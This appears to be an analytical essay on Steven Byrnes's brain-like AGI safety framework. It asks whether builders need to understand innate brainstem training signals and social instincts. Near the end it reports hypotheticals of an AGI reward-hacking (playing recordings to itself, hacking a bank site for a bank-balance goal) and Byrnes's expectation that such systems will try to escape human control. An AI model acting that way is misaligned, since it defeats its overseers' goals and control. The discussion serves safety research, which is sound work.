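Premise 3 depends on how narrowly we describe a signal's function. If the function of a newborn's interest in faces is to fill its view with things worth learning about, then a copy of the cortex needs something that does this. But a copy that learns from stored video doesn't need the signal if its function is only to turn a pair of eyes towards two dark patches above a third. A copy also doesn't have some of the needs that come from growing up. In the earlier example with invented figures, guidance was essential only because learning stopped after a certain number of hours, and an engineer can leave learning switched on.

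Byrnes gives a similar answer to people who think intelligence requires a body. He doubts that a whole body matters, and cites the poet Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who had lifelong quadriplegia. If hormones turned out to matter, he says, programmers could write virtual ones.

In chicks, thyroid hormone opens the sensitive period for imprinting. An engineer could replace the hormone with a number that rises and falls, but only if they knew about its role. Otherwise, they would not know that anything was missing. Premise 3 is reasonable if it concerns broad functions, but whether engineers can supply those functions depends on what they know, which is the subject of premise 4.

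### What Byrnes thinks a builder would need

Byrnes gives his own answer in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026. He sorts everything a Steering Subsystem could contain into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Do capable people have it? | Would future AGIs have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: what general intelligence requires | Curiosity; a drive to attend to people, language or technology; signals that help to set up the learning architecture | Yes, by definition | Yes |
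| B: everything else in people | Love, guilt and a sense of justice; hunger, disgust and fear of spiders | Often, but not always | Only if someone works out how it functions and persuades developers to include it |
| C: anything not found in people | A drive to increase a bank balance or to invent a better solar cell | No | Yes, unless someone persuades developers to leave it out |

Byrnes puts a question mark after each example in Category A, and says there may be others that he hasn't thought of.

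He is most confident about curiosity. Programs that learn from rewards seem to need it to do well, and he gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that such programs could not win for years. He thinks an AGI would need an innate curiosity drive only early in training, before it has learned that looking for new information is useful. An AGI that already knew a lot and was trying to invent a better solar cell would look for new information without that drive.

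But an AGI driven only by curiosity might not learn anything useful. Byrnes imagines one that spends eternity running Rule 110, a simple rule for turning one row of black and white cells into the next, which produces endlessly complicated patterns. Or it might study the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. Rewarding improved predictions helps an agent that gets stuck on random noise, but it wouldn't reliably help here, because the AGI could keep improving its predictions about clouds for years.

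Byrnes therefore expects an AGI to need something like the newborn's pull towards faces and speech. He cites Morton and Johnson for faces and Reynolds for speech. He says he isn't sure this is necessary, and that it too might matter only early in training.

He devotes one paragraph to the signals that help set up the architecture, and calls it "unhelpfully-vague". These signals include rewards, error signals and settings that go to particular parts of the Learning Subsystem. For example, he believes only part of it receives the main reward signal. An AGI will also have some architecture, so it might need some of the same signals, but he does not say which.

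Byrnes says that supplying all of this "doesn't strike me as too hard". A drive to attend to language requires only a program that can tell, even imperfectly, whether a sound is speech, and engineers can easily build one with existing tools. He thinks a competent researcher might find a good enough set of signals after a couple of tries, but he also says it might be extremely hard and that we should remain uncertain.

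So Byrnes accepts much of premises 2 and 3, with some doubt, and rejects premise 4. A builder would probably have to guide the learner, but could use crude substitutes without finding out how the brainstem does this.

In an earlier post, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), he argues that the brain probably does some useful things in ways that are practically impossible to understand. He compares them to the electronic circuits that Adrian Thompson produced in 1996 by simulated evolution. If this is right, a builder who insisted on understanding every circuit might wait forever. A reply in the comments makes the same distinction as his later post, saying that human intelligence needs subcortical signals that mark speech as important, but that building AGI does not require understanding human social instincts.

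### The case for needing the circuits

Speech is a convenient example because we already know what the signal is for. We know much less about most of the brainstem and hypothalamus. Byrnes himself, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), says they contain hundreds of specific circuits, most of which researchers have not bothered to measure. The circuits for hunger are an exception because they matter for treating obesity. If one of the unmeasured circuits helps the cortex learn, engineers have no description of it to base a substitute on.

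Adam Marblestone, who led the 2016 proposal about innate cost functions, has made the best case that the brain has many innate training signals. In his Asterisk essay, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored training signals. Engineers usually train a network on one simple objective, such as predicting the next word. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he offers a hunch that evolution may have built many objectives, which differ between brain areas and switch on at different stages of development.

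His essay offers some evidence from simpler brains. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical often involved in reward. Each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. The signals can also depend on the situation. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the song it memorised from an older bird. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. If an engineer copied the error signals but not the rule for suppressing them, the resulting robot bird would keep correcting its song during courtship.

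Marblestone also describes Byrnes's theory of "Thought Assessors", circuits in the Learning Subsystem that each learn to predict one thing the Steering Subsystem is about to do. For example, a small dark shape that darts towards you triggers an innate flinch. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns in the cortex tend to come just before a flinch, and can eventually respond to the word "spider". There may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits, each learning from its own innate signal, so an AGI that needed all of them would need just as many signals.

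However, many signals on the list, including Marblestone's examples of goosebumps and crying, have no obvious connection with intelligence. He says only that a brain-like AGI would need "at least a simple steering subsystem", plus something like Thought Assessors if it is to use learned concepts. His evidence supports the claim that brains have many teaching signals much better than the claim that a capable learner needs most of them.

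The order in which signals arrive may also matter. If later areas of the cortex build on what earlier ones have learned, the right signals might fail if they come at the wrong time. Engineers who copied an adult brain could also easily miss signals that exist only briefly during development. For example, the pathway whose loss left marmosets with poor reaching has mostly disappeared by adulthood.

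Guessing which signal goes to which area might not help much either. Byrnes cites a 2016 study by Glasser and colleagues that distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex. If each area could learn from any one of ten signals (an invented figure), there would be 10¹⁸⁰ ways to assign signals to areas, far more than anyone could try.

The worst practical problem may be that a missing signal looks like a faulty algorithm. Suppose an engineer has a copy of the cortical algorithm and gives it a 50% chance of being correct. The machine works only if both the algorithm and the signals are correct, and the two are independent. The engineer thinks the signals are easy and is 90% sure of them. If the machine then fails, the probability that the algorithm was correct falls to

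(0.5 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

and the engineer will probably discard it. But suppose the engineer should have been only 10% sure of the signals. The same failure would then lower the probability only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 47%

because the machine would almost certainly have failed anyway. An engineer who underestimated the signals could therefore throw away a correct copy of the cortex and spend years looking for another.

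Marblestone describes a similar difficulty to Patel. Nobody knows which learning method the cortex uses or how all its areas connect, so it's hard to tell whether current AI falls short because of its training signals or the way it represents sensory input.

### The case against

Engineers may be able to replace several innate signals at once. Suppose a dozen innate reactions, some undiscovered, all make a child spend its time on people, speech and useful objects. A large library of suitable video could replace all twelve. To assemble it, an engineer would need to know what a child should learn about, which is fairly obvious, but wouldn't need to know anything about the reactions.

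Existing AI models could also provide training signals. A model trained on people's pictures and text can detect whether a scene contains a face, a conversation or someone using a tool, and it could send the new learner a label or a reward each time. Such a model benefits indirectly from people's innate circuits, but premise 4 is about what engineers must know, and they can use the model without knowing anything about the brainstem.

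Trial and error is also more promising than it seems from the 10¹⁸⁰ possible combinations. If engineers could judge each area separately, testing ten signals in each of 180 areas would take only 1,800 tests. The number needed is probably somewhere between these figures, because some areas can't learn much until others have. Each test might require training a large system, which would be expensive, but engineers have no biological deadline.

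Byrnes expects much of the brain's detail to be optional for a brain-like AGI. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he notes that infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and that people without a cerebellum can live independently and hold a job. Some of the cortex's complexity may only speed up learning a little, or serve abilities such as smell that an AGI could do without. Where the details do matter, he says, engineers can "crib the answers" from published neuroscience. This only works for details that neuroscientists have already found.

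A crude substitute can cause trouble later, however, if it rewards the learner. An AGI rewarded whenever a classifier detected speech might learn to play recordings to itself all day. Byrnes suggests that an AGI may need this drive only early in training. If so, engineers could avoid the problem by turning the drive off in time.

These substitutes work best for signals that select or label what the cortex learns from, and are less useful for signals that act inside the learner. For example, no collection of videos can replace an error signal that has to reach one area and not its neighbour. Byrnes gives a good reason to think that engineers could replace a pull towards speech, but in his thin paragraph on architectural signals, he offers hardly any reason to think that they could replace signals such as this one.

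Still, engineers might learn about the architectural signals by studying the cortex. Byrnes complains that researchers who are good at algorithms are interested in the hypothalamus and brainstem only where these connect directly with the learning parts of the brain, such as the areas that release dopamine. But those are good places to learn which areas receive which signals, and when, and researchers could do so without knowing what makes the brainstem send a signal.

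Premise 4 therefore seems false as it stands. Builders would probably need to know roughly which kinds of signals reach which parts of the learner and when, but they would seldom need to know how an innate circuit computes a signal. They could learn some of what they need by experiment. This judgement is tentative because no one has yet copied the cortex's learning method, so it is unknown how badly a copy would do with poor guidance.

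### Whether intelligence needs social instincts

Byrnes finds it very hard to believe that a general intelligence could not develop without compassion, guilt or a wish for approval. If it couldn't, builders would have to understand these before they could build one. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and says they understood the world, themselves, language and science, and could carry out elaborate plans. We would call a machine that could do all this an AGI. He adds that people with autism, people with schizophrenia and a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala, all have general intelligence, although their social drives differ greatly.

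One highly capable person who lacks an instinct is enough to show that people can be highly capable without it. But it is hard to show that the person never had the instinct. Byrnes thinks that these groups' drives vary in strength, and that some may be so weak that they are effectively missing. He doesn't think the groups have fundamentally different innate circuits.

One objection is that these people may have had ordinary social signals when they most needed them. If so, the absence of those signals in adulthood is weak evidence that they could have learned without them as children. At two months, infants who were later diagnosed with autism looked at people's eyes about as much as other infants did. A sociopath may likewise have turned towards faces and voices as a baby, and learned to talk because it was rewarding. Most of these people also grew up among adults who spoke to them, taught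 them and corrected them.

The objection has less force against Byrnes than it first seems, because he puts the drive to attend to people in Category A. He also says that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys, so they must have some social instincts. An AGI could have a version of a human upbringing by learning from what people have written and recorded.

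But the line between attending to people and having social instincts isn't sharp. A child might learn a lot from adults because it wants their approval, and Byrnes would put that wish in Category B. Sociopaths may strongly want status or admiration, even if they have little compassion. His examples therefore support the claim that intelligence doesn't require compassion or guilt, but give much weaker support to his broader claim that no aspect of social instincts is essential.

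Byrnes's narrower claim, that the desire to behave ethically depends on innate social drives, is the one that matters for safety. Sociopaths can correctly answer questions about what is fair or honourable, but the answers don't motivate them. If a machine can become highly capable without compassion, we can't count on its intelligence to make it compassionate.

### Which circuits researchers should understand first

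Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain into a part that learns and an older part that supplies drives, argues that copying the cortex is safe. In his view, a cortex alone has no goals, so it is no more dangerous than a map. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. An AGI that does things will also have a Steering Subsystem, and its safety depends heavily on what the builders put there. If premises 2 and 3 are even roughly right, Hawkins's reassurance fails, because a cortical algorithm without steering signals would not be very useful.

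If premise 4 is false, builders could produce capable systems before anyone understands human social drives. Byrnes expects this to happen by default. Researchers would copy the Learning Subsystem, add the few drives it needs, and choose a goal of their own. A company might reward its system for increasing a bank balance. He says this would work well at first, but a more capable system would find strategies nobody intended, such as borrowing money or hacking the bank's website.

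He expects such systems to eventually try to escape human control. This prediction is more disputed than the rest, but even someone who rejects it has reason to worry about a very capable machine with no concern for people.

Byrnes would therefore like researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, especially how they produce social instincts, and the cortex much later. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he says the field is doing the opposite. He estimates that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They mostly study how a reward changes what the brain has learned, whereas he wants to know how the brain calculates the reward. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand, because much of it follows one design, while the hypothalamus is full of circuits that each do something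 different.

Byrnes guesses that turning a complete algorithm into a trained AGI would add only a couple of years. If the circuits behind compassion are as complicated as he fears, that would not be enough time to understand them. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could come sooner or later.

Connectomics, which maps how neurons connect, is one way to change the order. Byrnes thinks it would help much more with the hypothalamus and brainstem than with the cortex. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, and only indirectly how it learned it. The wiring of the hypothalamus is much closer to what researchers want to know, but a map alone would not explain what the circuits do. Byrnes also worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from chimpanzees', so the most useful maps would be of human brains, which are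 among the hardest to make.

If premise 4 is true after all, builders would have to learn about some innate circuits before they could succeed. This would slow them down and leave more time for safety research, which Byrnes considers very valuable. But builders could stop once they understood what makes a system capable, without learning what makes people care about others. A full account of how infants find faces would cover which patterns attract the eyes and which circuit moves them, but not why people want to comfort a crying stranger. The sociopaths Byrnes knew were interested in other people, but that interest did not make them kind.

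Some of the knowledge might still carry over. The same maps and experiments could reveal both kinds of circuit, and researchers who learned how one innate signal reaches the cortex would have a better idea of where to look for others. Marblestone hopes understanding how the brain produces social rewards could help engineers design a reward function that makes an AGI want to help people. But he cautions in Asterisk that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

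Marblestone also points out that much of this depends on AGI being brain-like. Byrnes thinks language models will not become AGI, but many AI researchers think they could. If those researchers are right, Marblestone says, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.
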